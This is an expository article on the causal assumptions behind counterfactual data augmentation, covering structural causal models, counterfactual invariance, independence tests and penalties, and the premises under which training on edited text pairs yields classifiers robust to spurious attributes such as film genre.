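# When Counterfactual Data Augmentation Is Sound: The Causal Assumptions Behind Training on Edited Pairs

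## What counterfactual data augmentation is and the causal terms it relies on

Counterfactual data augmentation trains machine-learning models on edited copies of their training examples. Each copy shows what the input would have been if one thing about it had been different. For example, a film review might be edited to describe a film in another genre, or a sentence about a man might be edited to be about a woman. The aim is to teach a model to ignore features that should not affect its answer, or to use those that should. Much of the research concerns text classifiers, which assign a label such as "positive" or "toxic" to a piece of writing. Developers now apply the same idea to training language models.

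The term "counterfactual" comes from the theory of causation, where it means a statement about what would have happened under different conditions. A method that claims to train on counterfactuals relies on that theory's assumptions, whether or not its users state them.

### Two edits of one review

Suppose a classifier predicts a film's star rating, Y, from the text of a review, X. The film's genre is Z. One training example reads "A slow, clumsy horror film with one good scene", and its author gave the film 3 stars out of 10.

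An editor could change the genre and keep the 3-star rating, producing "A slow, clumsy romance with one good scene". This is a label-preserving edit. Training on both versions with the same rating discourages a classifier from treating genre as evidence of quality. The editor could instead keep the genre and change the judgement, producing "A tense, clever horror film with one weak scene", now rated 8 stars. This is a label-flipping edit, a minimal change that makes a different label correct. Both versions contain the word "horror", so the classifier can't use it to distinguish the 3-star review from the 8-star one and has to rely on words that differ, such as "clumsy" and "clever".

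*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), matches the two edits to two tests of a model. An invariance test changes something causally unrelated to the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the label and checks that the prediction changes. Augmentation adds these kinds of edited text to the training set. With label-preserving edits, developers can also add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the gap between the model's two predictions, |f(X(z)) − f(X(z′))|, where f is the model and X(z) is the text as it would have been with genre z.

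The edits can come from people, from lists of words to swap, or from a program that rewrites the text. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to make edits that flip the label. One edit changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" one and 3 stars to 8. Papers use the term "counterfactual data augmentation" differently. *CoBA* (2025), which proposes a broader kind of augmentation against several biases at once, describes earlier counterfactual methods as minimal changes that flip the label, while Feder and colleagues include both kinds of edit.

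### Structural causal models and interventions

To say what a text "would have been", one needs some account of how it came about. The standard account is the structural causal model, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes as two sets of variables and a set of functions. Some variables are background factors, U, which the model leaves unexplained. The model explains the others, each through an equation that gives its value from its causes. For the film reviews, a simple version has three equations:

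- Z = f_Z(U): the reviewer's tastes and circumstances determine which genre of film they watch.
- Y = f_Y(U): the same background, which includes the quality of the film, determines the rating.
- X = f_X(Y, Z, U): the rating, the genre and the reviewer's way of writing determine the text.

The equals sign here means assignment, which works in one direction only. A different film would have led to a different text, but retyping the text does not change which film the reviewer saw. Leaving Z out of the equation for Y means assuming that genre itself has no effect on the rating. Someone who thinks that horror films are worse because they are horror films would include Z in that equation.

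An intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting Z to "romance" by intervention, written do(Z = romance), makes everyone watch a romance whatever their tastes, which is different from selecting the people who happened to watch one. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. A low reading on the machine's built-in barometer is normally strong evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change.

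### How "horror" comes to predict a low rating

Genre can predict ratings without affecting them, for example through confounding, in which a common cause influences both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, suggest that fans of romantic comedies may rate all films higher than horror fans do.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the reviewers are harsh and give a low rating 70% of the time, while the other half are generous and do so 30% of the time, whatever the genre. Harsh reviewers choose horror for 80% of their films and romance for the rest, and generous reviewers do the opposite. The share of horror reviews with a low rating is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, compared with 38% for romance. If we intervene and assign the films by coin toss, half the reviews in each genre come from harsh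 reviewers, so the share of low ratings is 50% in both. The original 24-point gap came entirely from the reviewers' choice of genre.

The other route is selection, where the rule for including examples depends on both genre and rating. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will be associated with *high* ratings. So the same attribute can be associated with high or low ratings depending on how the examples were gathered, and you can't tell which from the text of a single review.

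A classifier trained on reviews from the harsh and generous reviewers will put weight on the word "horror" if that improves its predictions. Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance "a feature, not a bug", since a model should use any helpful correlation unless it is instructed not to. Genre is then a spurious attribute, because it predicts the label in training but should not influence the prediction. The core features, X*, are the parts of the text, such as "clumsy", that carry information about the rating and that genre does not affect. A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data through the spurious attribute and fails when the correlation changes.

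The failure appears under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The crude shortcut "low if horror, high if romance" is right 62% of the time on the invented reviewers above. At a festival where the organisers assign films at random, it is right half the time, no better than guessing. Feder and colleagues describe a more serious case, a classifier that reads patient records from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. The hospital is the confounder, since hospitals differ both in how common the condition is and in how they format records, including the standard text at the top of each one. The classifier learns to recognise the hospital from its formatting, and its accuracy drops on records from hospitals outside its training data.

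A model may not exploit a correlation in its training data, and label-preserving edits can test whether it does. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, examined MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs that a classifier must label according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. They had a language model remove such patterns while keeping the relation between the two sentences, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. Of ten candidate patterns, BERT, a widely used text model, relied on nine. Its close relative RoBERTa relied on six, although it had trained on the same examples. On sentiment classification, they found no pattern that the classifiers exploited. Kaushik and colleagues did find "horror" among the strongest negative words in simple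 linear models of film reviews, but the genre shortcut is best treated as an illustration rather than a defect of every sentiment classifier.

### Computing a counterfactual

An intervention concerns a whole population, such as what ratings or texts would look like if everyone watched a romance, while a counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened, such as what a particular reviewer would have written about a romance. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with images. If we generate images of a given object and set the background by intervention, they may vary widely in everything else. The counterfactual version of a single photograph should look identical to the original except for its background. Augmentation needs this second kind of image, or its equivalent in text.

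Pearl gives a procedure in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors U from what was observed.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable in question with the new value.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else from the altered equations, keeping the inferred U.

A two-equation linear model is enough to see the steps at work. The arithmetic below is that of Özçep, in *Counterfactuals*, a set of university lecture slides, transferred to film reviews. Let Z be how frightening a film is, from 1 to 3, and let X be the number of grim words in the review. U is the reviewer's taste for the dark, which affects both the choice of film and the choice of words:

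Z = U
X = Z + U

Suppose a reviewer watched a film with Z = 1 and used X = 2 grim words. How many would the same reviewer have used about a film with Z = 2? In the abduction step, Z = U gives U = 1, which agrees with the observed X, since 1 + 1 = 2. The action step replaces the equation Z = U with Z = 2. The prediction step then gives X = 2 + 1 = 3.

A real review of a film with Z = 2 can't replace these steps, because the reviewer who chose that film has U = 2 and wrote 2 + 2 = 4 grim words. The table gives the results for three types of reviewer.

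| Taste U | Film watched Z | Grim words written X | X had Z been 1 | X had Z been 2 | X had Z been 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Reading along a row changes only the film, while reading down the column of words actually written changes both the film and the reviewer. Özçep gives the three types probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the average U is 5/3. If everyone had to watch a film with Z = 2, they would therefore write 2 + 5/3, or about 3.67, grim words on average. The question "How many grim words go with Z = 2?" thus has three correct answers: 4 among those who chose such a film, 3.67 if everyone had to watch one, and 3 for the reviewer in question.

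Linear models allow a shortcut. In *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, Pearl shows that one can compute a counterfactual by adding the effect of the change to the best estimate of the outcome given the evidence. One extra unit of Z raises X by 1, so the answer is 2 + 1 × (2 − 1) = 3, as before.

The gap between 3 and 4 matters for training. If we pair the real Z = 1 review with the real Z = 2 review and train a classifier to treat the difference between them as irrelevant, it learns to ignore two grim words. Only one of those words is due to genre. The other reflects the reviewer's taste, which may well be relevant to the rating, in which case the classifier would be discarding information it needs.

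Matching the reviews more closely may not help. In the same paper, Pearl traces a long-lived statistical fallacy to the habit of translating "holding a variable constant" into "looking only at cases where it has the same value". Suppose a review's length depends on both the film's genre and the reviewer's enthusiasm. Horror and romance reviews of equal length will then tend to come from reviewers of unequal enthusiasm, so matching on length introduces a difference in enthusiasm.

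Nobody has the equations for real text. A review reflects its author's mood, vocabulary, education and patience, and no one can solve for these as we solved for U above. An editor who rewrites a horror review as a romance review has to do the three steps by judgement. The editor keeps whatever belongs to this author and this opinion, changes whatever follows from the genre, and guesses which features are which.

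### From classifiers to language models

People who train language models face the same difficulty, with higher stakes. A model may endorse an opinion because the user has stated it, or vary its advice with a name or dialect that hints at the user's race or sex. A reward model, which learns from preference judgements to score another model's responses, may score an answer higher because of its length. Each of these cues can correlate with the better response in the training data without making it better. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pattern-finding stages of their method on preference data from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, and found spurious correlations there too. They did not test whether a reward model used them.

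The remedies use the same kind of edited pair as the film review example. Consistency training, for example, trains a language model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. But training only rewards a model for its behaviour on the pairs it sees. A classifier can learn to ignore the word "horror" and still give a lower rating to any film with a haunted house. We therefore need to know which assumptions ensure that a model trained on edited pairs has learned the intended invariance.

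## Counterfactual invariance and how it differs from statistical independence

A model is counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives the same output to every version of an input that differs only through a change in Z. Veitch and colleagues introduced the definition and write it as

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′,

where X(z) is, as before, the text as it would have been with Z set to z. The equation may fail only in cases that have zero probability. A rating model is invariant to genre if it gives each review the rating it would have given to the same reviewer's text about a film in another genre.

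No ordinary dataset can confirm that a model is counterfactually invariant, because it contains only the review each person wrote about a film, not the one they would have written had Z been different. Veitch and colleagues therefore asked what patterns an invariant model must show in observable data, which consist of texts, their labels and a record of Z. The answer depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

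### Three parts of a text

In principle one could list every feature of a review, such as topic, tone and length, and work out what each one causes. Veitch and colleagues call this "a herculean task" and instead divide the text by its causal relations to Y and Z:

- The core features, X*, such as "clumsy", are the part that Z does not affect.
- The Z-only part may change with Z but has no causal link to Y. A mention of a haunted house might belong here.
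- The entangled part has causal links to both. If the comedian Adam Sandler appears in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, his name is evidence about the rating, and what it is evidence for depends on the genre.

They prove that, at least when Z is discrete, such as genre, a model is invariant exactly when its output depends on X* alone. An invariant model therefore also ignores the entangled part, even where it would help.

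The association between Y and Z is *purely spurious* if Y is independent of X given X* and Z. That is, given the core features and the genre, the rest of the text adds no information about the rating. The haunted house meets this condition, but Sandler's name does not.

### Causal and anti-causal prediction

Predicting a film's rating from a review is an anti-causal task. The reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the text, so the label causes the input. The hospital example from Feder and colleagues is also anti-causal, since the physician's diagnosis shapes the record.

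For the causal direction, Veitch and colleagues use product reviews and their "helpful" votes. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Here Z is the review's sentiment, and the developer wants the predicted helpfulness to stay the same when "Great shoes!" is changed to "Bad shoes!" Sentiment can still be associated with helpfulness in two ways. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and that detail is entangled because it really does make the review more helpful. Sentiment and helpfulness may also share a cause, such as the type of product. Perhaps books attract more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily.

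The causal direction depends on the task, even when the text is the same. For the same collection of reviews, predicting the star rating is anti-causal, but predicting the votes is causal.

### What invariance implies in observed data

Theorem 3.2 of the paper gives a condition that every invariant model must meet in each structure.

| Direction | Source of the association between Y and Z | What an invariant model must satisfy |
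|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Causal | Confounding, without selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Causal | Selection, without confounding; purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

Independence of Z, the marginal test, means that the model's outputs have the same distribution in every genre. Independence given Y, the conditional test, means that they have the same distribution in every genre among texts with the same label. (In work on fairness these are demographic parity and equalised odds.)

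The reasons lie in how X* is connected to Z. In the anti-causal structure, they are connected only through the label. Horror reviews may contain "clumsy" more often because they have lower ratings, but among reviews with 3 stars, genre doesn't help predict whether the word appears. In the causal structure with confounding, X* and the confounder both influence Y but not each other, so X* is independent of Z in the full data. X* and Z become dependent among reviews with the same label, because a helpful review that lacks one of the two influences that make reviews helpful probably has the other. Selection has a similar effect. If reviews enter the dataset depending on their votes and sentiment, X* and Z are already dependent in the dataset, and comparing reviews with equal labels removes that dependence.

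Using the wrong test can be costly. Suppose a film review is favourable (Y = 1) or unfavourable (Y = 0), the film is a romance (Z = 1) or a horror film (Z = 0), and Z agrees with Y in 80% of cases. A set of 1,000 reviews might look like this:

| | Romance (Z = 1) | Horror (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable (Y = 1) | 400 | 100 |
| Unfavourable (Y = 0) | 100 | 400 |

If the label Y can be predicted perfectly from the core features, a perfectly accurate invariant model outputs Y, which is 1 for 80% of romance reviews and 20% of horror reviews. Whatever the genre, the model outputs 1 for every favourable review and 0 for every unfavourable one. Its output is therefore independent of genre given the label, but not independent of genre overall, where the rates differ by 60 percentage points.

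If a developer enforces the marginal test anyway, the model must output 1 equally often in both genres, although the true shares are 80% and 20%. Whatever the common rate is, the error rates in the two genres add up to at least 60 percentage points, so accuracy can't exceed 70%. A model can reach 70% only by treating the genres differently, for example by calling 300 unfavourable horror reviews favourable. A model that uses the core features alone can pass only by outputting 1 equally often for favourable and unfavourable reviews, which makes it no more accurate than a coin toss. The test therefore favours models that depend on genre, which is the dependence the developer wanted to remove.

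The opposite mistake can occur in the causal direction. Suppose half of all product reviews are about books and are positive, the other half are about clothes and are negative, and the text never reveals the product. Half of the reviews in each group are detailed. A review has a 10% chance of counting as helpful, plus 40 percentage points if it is detailed and 40 if it is about a book. Detail is the core feature, and since it is equally common in positive and negative reviews, a model that relies on it passes the marginal test. But among helpful reviews, 64% of the positive ones are detailed compared with 83% of the negative ones, so the same model would fail the conditional test.

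### Passing the test without being invariant

The tests are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. They compare groups of texts, whereas the definition concerns each text and its own counterfactual.

Suppose half of all reviewers write long sentences about romances and short ones about horror films, while the other half do the reverse, and this habit is unrelated to their taste or ratings. A model that outputs 1 for long sentences then outputs 1 for half the reviews in each genre, at every rating, so its output is independent of genre both overall and at each rating. Yet if we changed the genre and had each reviewer write again, every output would flip.

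The construction comes from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), which also calculates how much the tests leave undetermined in the simplest case. If a model outputs 0 with probability p in both genres, the share of texts whose output would stay the same if the genre changed can be anywhere from |1 − 2p| to 1. At p = 0.5 that range is 0 to 1, and no observational data can narrow it. The paper proves more generally that no set of independence conditions puts any lower limit on how often f(X(z)) equals f(X(z′)) for a model with two possible outputs.

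Veitch and colleagues describe two more cases in which a model's output can be independent of Z in the data even though Z affects the output. The training data may lack some values of Z, or the causal graph may omit a common cause of Z and X.

A word can affect the correct label even when it is uncorrelated with the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses a toy grammar in which favourable reviews contain phrases such as "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and unfavourable ones contain "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". If negation is equally common in both, the word "isn't" does not help predict the label by itself. But swapping "is" for "isn't" reverses the meaning of the sentence, so a good classifier should change its prediction.

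A still more discouraging result, from Fawkes and Evans, is that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. "Almost all" means that if the model's probabilities were drawn at random, the chance of an exception would be zero. How far this applies to text is debatable. If a reviewer would call the film "clumsy" in any genre, then genre has exactly no effect on that word choice. Language may contain many such cases, even though a random draw of probabilities would never produce one. But nobody has shown that the features of a text separate cleanly, and Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) concede in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that it may be impossible to separate those that indicate Y from those associated with Z.

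### Enforcing the tests with a penalty

Since the tests need only ordinary data, a developer can train a model to pass them without any edited pairs. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If a and a′ are the model's outputs on two random texts with Z = 0, and b and b′ its outputs on two random texts with Z = 1, then

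MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E is the average and k is a similarity score, close to 1 for nearly equal outputs and close to 0 for very different ones. If outputs resemble each other as much across the groups as within them, the three terms cancel. With the usual bell-shaped k, the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The marginal penalty is the MMD between outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs computed separately for each label. Training minimises the prediction error plus the penalty weighted by λ. The developer needs a record of Z for each training text, or a proxy such as the star rating for sentiment. Later research applies the same penalty to reward models.

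Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment they created the spurious attribute, Z, by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". This let them produce the exact counterfactual of any review by swapping the suffixes. The suffix agreed with the label, a high or low star rating, in 30% of training examples. In this anti-causal task, the conditional penalty cut the share of predictions that flipped after a swap to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty cut it to 2.8% at best, and strong marginal penalties badly damaged accuracy, much as in the 1,000-review example.

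For a more natural test, they took Z to be sentiment and created one task in each causal direction. The causal task was to predict helpfulness, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing". They tested the models by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

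They also varied how often sentiment and label agreed in the test data. The models had trained on data where the two agreed 30% of the time. As agreement rose, the accuracy of unpenalised models fell sharply, and at 80% agreement the unpenalised causal model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on the original distribution. On MNLI, with the presence of negation words as Z, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement. These experiments are good evidence that the causal direction matters. They are weaker evidence of invariance in general, because swapping adjectives from a list is only one of the ways a writer could change sentiment.

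Penalties have performed less well in later benchmarks. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers on text from two sources, with positive labels about four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed the imbalance at test time. The tasks were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting patients' deaths and detecting hate speech. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of source and label, averaged over the three tasks.

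| Method | Worst-group accuracy under the reversed association |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 |
| MMD penalty | 0.58 |
| CDANN, which trains the model to hide the source given the label | 0.56 |
| Discarding examples until source and label are independent | 0.65 |

The last method, balancing, is simpler than any penalty and did best. But Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that whether it is appropriate also depends on the causal direction. On an anti-causal task with digit images and a purely spurious colour cue, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.38 to 0.84. On the causal task of predicting review helpfulness, it made performance more stable but reduced overall accuracy on the training distribution from 0.66 to 0.57.

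Balancing can even make an otherwise correct penalty incorrect. In the invented example of books and clothes, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are detailed. If we reweight the data so that sentiment and helpfulness become independent, those shares become 40% and 60%. The core feature now depends on Z, so a marginal penalty will teach the model to discard it. Schrouff and colleagues found this pattern on the Amazon reviews, where moderate marginal penalties helped on the original data but made performance less stable after balancing.

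All of this assumes the developer knows the causal structure. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents a method that tries to infer it from data gathered in several environments, such as different hospitals or picture styles. During training, the method measures how badly the model violates each of three candidate independence conditions, and gradually favours the condition that is easiest to satisfy without losing accuracy. On simulated data from an anti-causal structure, it chose correctly in 95% of runs with 5,000 examples but only 68% with 500. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, none of the three conditions held exactly.

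Knowing the structure is not enough either. Behnam and Wang also tested models on coloured digits whose colour mostly matched the label in training and mostly contradicted it in testing. The penalty from *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) targets the correct condition for this task, but the model trained with it had 10% accuracy, compared with 27% for ordinary training. Their own method reached 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had used test accuracy to choose the strength of the penalty.

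Veitch and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory requires X* and Z to have no common cause. In the earlier example of grim words, the reviewer's taste was a common cause, so a marginal penalty would remove the influence of taste as well as that of genre.

### When an invariant model works elsewhere

A model that always gives the same output is invariant but useless, so invariance alone does not guarantee accuracy. Veitch and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that, under the conditions below, the invariant model with the lowest expected error in training is also the best invariant model in deployment. The theorem covers deployment settings that share the training data's causal graph and overall distribution of labels but differ in the confounding or selection that links Y and Z. For example, films with few reviews might be absent from training and common in deployment.

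The proof comes down to one quantity. For the usual measures of error, the best invariant prediction is E[Y | X*], the average label given the core features. It therefore has to be the same in both settings, and this is the stability assumption. In the anti-causal structure it follows from Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X*) = P(X* | Y) P(Y) / P(X*).

The way opinions produce words, P(X* | Y), does not depend on the confounder, and P(Y) is the same by assumption. A similar argument applies when there is selection but no confounding, as long as the association is purely spurious.

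Confounding in the causal direction needs more. Besides a purely spurious association and no selection, the confounder U must add its effect to that of the core features:

Y = g(X*) + h(U) + noise.

Suppose that detail makes clothing reviews more helpful, raising the chance of a helpful rating from 30% to 70%, but makes book reviews less helpful, lowering it from 70% to 30%. If 80% of the training reviews concern clothes, 62% of detailed reviews are helpful. If only 20% of the reviews in deployment concern clothes, the figure is 38%. Provided that half of the reviews are detailed, half are helpful in both settings, so the overall distribution of labels does not reveal the change. A model that learned to treat detail as a sign of helpfulness is now wrong more often than right, despite its invariance to sentiment. If the effect were additive, detail would raise the chance by the same amount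 for books and clothes, and the model would keep its accuracy.

Stability can also fail because P(X* | Y) changes, as it does if reviewers begin to use "sick" as praise. Invariance to genre does not protect against this change.

Even where the theorem holds, another model may be more accurate than the best invariant one. Veitch and colleagues show that the invariant model has the best worst-case performance across the permitted deployment settings if the association is purely spurious and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. A model that uses genre is more accurate than the invariant model when genre and rating are associated as in training, but less accurate in some permitted setting where that association is reversed.

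The guarantee fails if the entangled part helps prediction in every setting. In their counterexample, the whole input is X = AND(Y, Z), which equals 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. Changing Z can change X, so an invariant model has to ignore X and give a constant answer. Yet X = 1 implies Y = 1 in every setting. If Y and Z are independent coin tosses, predicting Y = 1 when X = 1 and Y = 0 otherwise is right 75% of the time, while a constant answer is right 50% of the time.

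Planning for the worst setting can also reduce accuracy when the actual change is mild. If an invariant model is right 75% of the time in every setting, and a shortcut agrees with the label in 80% of training cases, the shortcut remains the better predictor until its agreement falls below 75%. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives a general proof that predicting from stable features is optimal in the worst case, but the proof lets the other features vary almost without restriction, and few deployments involve changes that extreme.

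Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, looked for the benefit in 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome, both in the original setting and in a new one. Nastl and Hardt tested a related idea, since they selected causes of Y and did not seek invariance to a named Z, but it depends on the same kind of stability.

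Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the data did not meet the theory's conditions. In the three datasets they re-examined, many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal had some of the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many non-causal features were stable. In a simulation where the effect of the non-causal features changed sign, the causal model predicted better. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their results do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions probably fail in such data. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, and on either account a developer needs evidence that a feature's relationship with the outcome is stable before relying on it.

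A few labelled examples from the deployment setting can supply some of that evidence. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. Some symptoms will look different there, so a model based only on causes such as genetic risk is the cautious choice. But if another symptom looks the same in both populations, a model that includes it is also stable and may be more accurate. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled examples needed to choose reliably between two such models grows in inverse proportion to the difference in their expected error. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is easiest to use when the deployment setting has changed a lot.

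## Why training on counterfactual pairs can work, premise by premise

A model can pass the independence tests without being invariant. Training on edited pairs avoids this problem because it uses each text with its own counterpart. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues) gives the best formal argument that such training produces a robust classifier. The argument covers only label-preserving edits, so label-flipping edits need a different one.

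The main example is a classifier that reads clinical notes and predicts a patient's condition. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can become a shortcut, as hospital formatting did in the earlier example. The proposed remedy is to train on versions of every note as each caregiver would have written it.

### The setting

Let Y be the patient's condition, Z the caregiver and X the note. The causal graph is anti-causal:

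Y → X* → X ← Z, with Y and Z correlated.

The condition affects the note only through the core features X*, and the caregiver affects only the rest. Y and Z may be correlated for any reason as long as neither causes the other. The joint probability of all four variables is then a product of four factors:

P(X | X*, Z) × P(X* | Y) × P(Y) × P(Z | Y).

Feder, Wald and colleagues hold the first three factors fixed and let P(Z | Y) be anything. The hospital that uses the classifier may therefore assign patients to caregivers in any way, even the reverse of the training hospital's. But it must have the same mix of conditions and describe them the same way in its notes. They also assume that some function e recovers the core features exactly from the text, X* = e(X), although nobody needs to know e.

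This set of distributions includes the *balanced population*, written P⊥, in which each value of Z has the same probability whatever the label.

### Why the balanced population gives the right classifier

According to Lemma 1 of the paper, the most accurate classifier in the balanced population also has the lowest worst-case error over the whole set, and its error rate is the same in every member of the set. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, had already proved a close relative of this result. The argument has three steps:

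- If a classifier uses X* alone, its error rate depends only on how often each value of X* occurs with each label, which is P(X* | Y)P(Y). Both factors are fixed, so the error rate is the same throughout the set.
- In the balanced population, Z carries no information about Y. Once we know X*, the rest of the text can tell us only about Z, so the best classifier uses X* alone.
- Any rival classifier makes at least as many errors in the balanced population. Since that population belongs to the set, the rival's worst case is at least as bad too.

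So a developer with data from the balanced population could train in the ordinary way. Makar and colleagues tried this with photographs of water birds and land birds they had placed on water or land backgrounds. When bird and background were unrelated in the training data, all their models worked on test sets where the two were correlated.

Real training data come from some other member of the set. To get from one to the other, Feder, Wald and colleagues define the augmented risk. If there are N examples and K values of Z, and x̂ᵢ(z) is the version of text i edited to have value z, the augmented risk of a classifier h is

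R̂_aug(h) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σ_z ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(z)), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Each text appears once for every value of Z, always with its original label. With unlimited data and perfect edits, the augmented risk equals the risk in the balanced population:

1. Start with the average over z of E[ℓ(h(X̂(z)), Y)], taken over the training distribution.
2. Replace each edited text X̂(z) with the true counterfactual X(z), which is legitimate if the edits are faithful.
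3. Replace Y with Y(z), the label the case would have had under Z = z. If Z is irrelevant to the label, the two are equal.
4. The result is the average loss when we intervene and set Z to each of its values in turn, which is the loss in the balanced population.

### The six premises

The two arguments together rest on six premises.

1. Irrelevance: changing Z changes neither the correct label nor X*. This is what allows an editor to copy the old label onto the new text. If horror films really were worse because of their genre, some copies would carry wrong labels, and the classifier would learn from them.

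2. Recoverability: the text determines X* exactly. Without this, the best classifier in the balanced population may lean on Z. In the earlier counterexample, X = AND(Y, Z), the input reveals nothing about Y when Z = 0. Predicting Y = X is the best rule in the balanced population, but its accuracy falls from 75% to 50% if Z is 0 whenever Y is 1.

3. Stability: P(Y) and P(X* | Y) are the same in deployment as in training. This keeps the error rate constant across the set. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of favourable reviews and 70% of unfavourable ones. Its accuracy is 80% when the two are equally common and 74% when four reviews in five are unfavourable, even if it ignores genre completely. The remaining factor, P(X | X*, Z), is less delicate. Horror reviewers may adopt new phrases without doing any harm, provided that the same function e still recovers X*.

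4. Faithful edits: the edited text is what the author would have written had Z been different. Otherwise the augmented rows are a sample from some population other than the balanced one.

5. Coverage: the edits vary every spurious attribute over every value it takes in deployment. The average over z includes only the values someone wrote edits for, and the loss puts no constraint on the classifier's behaviour elsewhere. Makar and colleagues included a model trained on randomly flipped and rotated bird photographs. It did not achieve the desired robustness, which they attribute to transformations that leave the link between bird and background intact.

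6. Learning: training finds a classifier whose augmented loss is close to the lowest possible. The other five premises determine which classifier is best on the augmented data. They don't guarantee that a neural network will reach it.

When there are two labels and two values of Z, the sixth premise implies a limit on how often a classifier changes its answer between the two versions of a text. If the two answers differ, exactly one is wrong, so the share of pairs on which the answer changes is at most twice the classifier's error rate on the augmented data. With an error rate of 3%, the answer can change on at most 6% of pairs. The limit is loose when the task is hard. If even the best classifier makes errors on 25% of reviews, its answer could change on up to half of the pairs, and adding a penalty on the difference between the two outputs might be worthwhile.

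Feder, Wald and colleagues note that their approach is also valid beyond this graph, for other problems in which the association is purely spurious. In the causal direction, though, stability needs its own justification, as the example of books and clothes showed.

### A thousand reviews

Suppose we have 1,000 film reviews, half favourable and half unfavourable, and 90% of them are either favourable reviews of romance films or unfavourable reviews of horror films. An editor writes a second version of each review, switching the genre between romance and horror but keeping the rating.

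| | Favourable romance | Favourable horror | Unfavourable romance | Unfavourable horror | Accuracy of predicting from genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Edited copies | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Both together | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Suppose the core features support a rule that is right 85% of the time in either genre. On the original reviews, the shortcut is more accurate. Combining the two rules doesn't improve on the shortcut, because the best classifier follows the genre whenever they disagree. On the augmented data, the core rule is still right 85% of the time, while the shortcut is no better than chance.

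The same change is visible in a classifier's probabilities. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work with the same graph and show that a well-trained classifier's odds are the product of two numbers:

odds given the whole text = odds given X* × P(Z | Y = 1) / P(Z | Y = 0).

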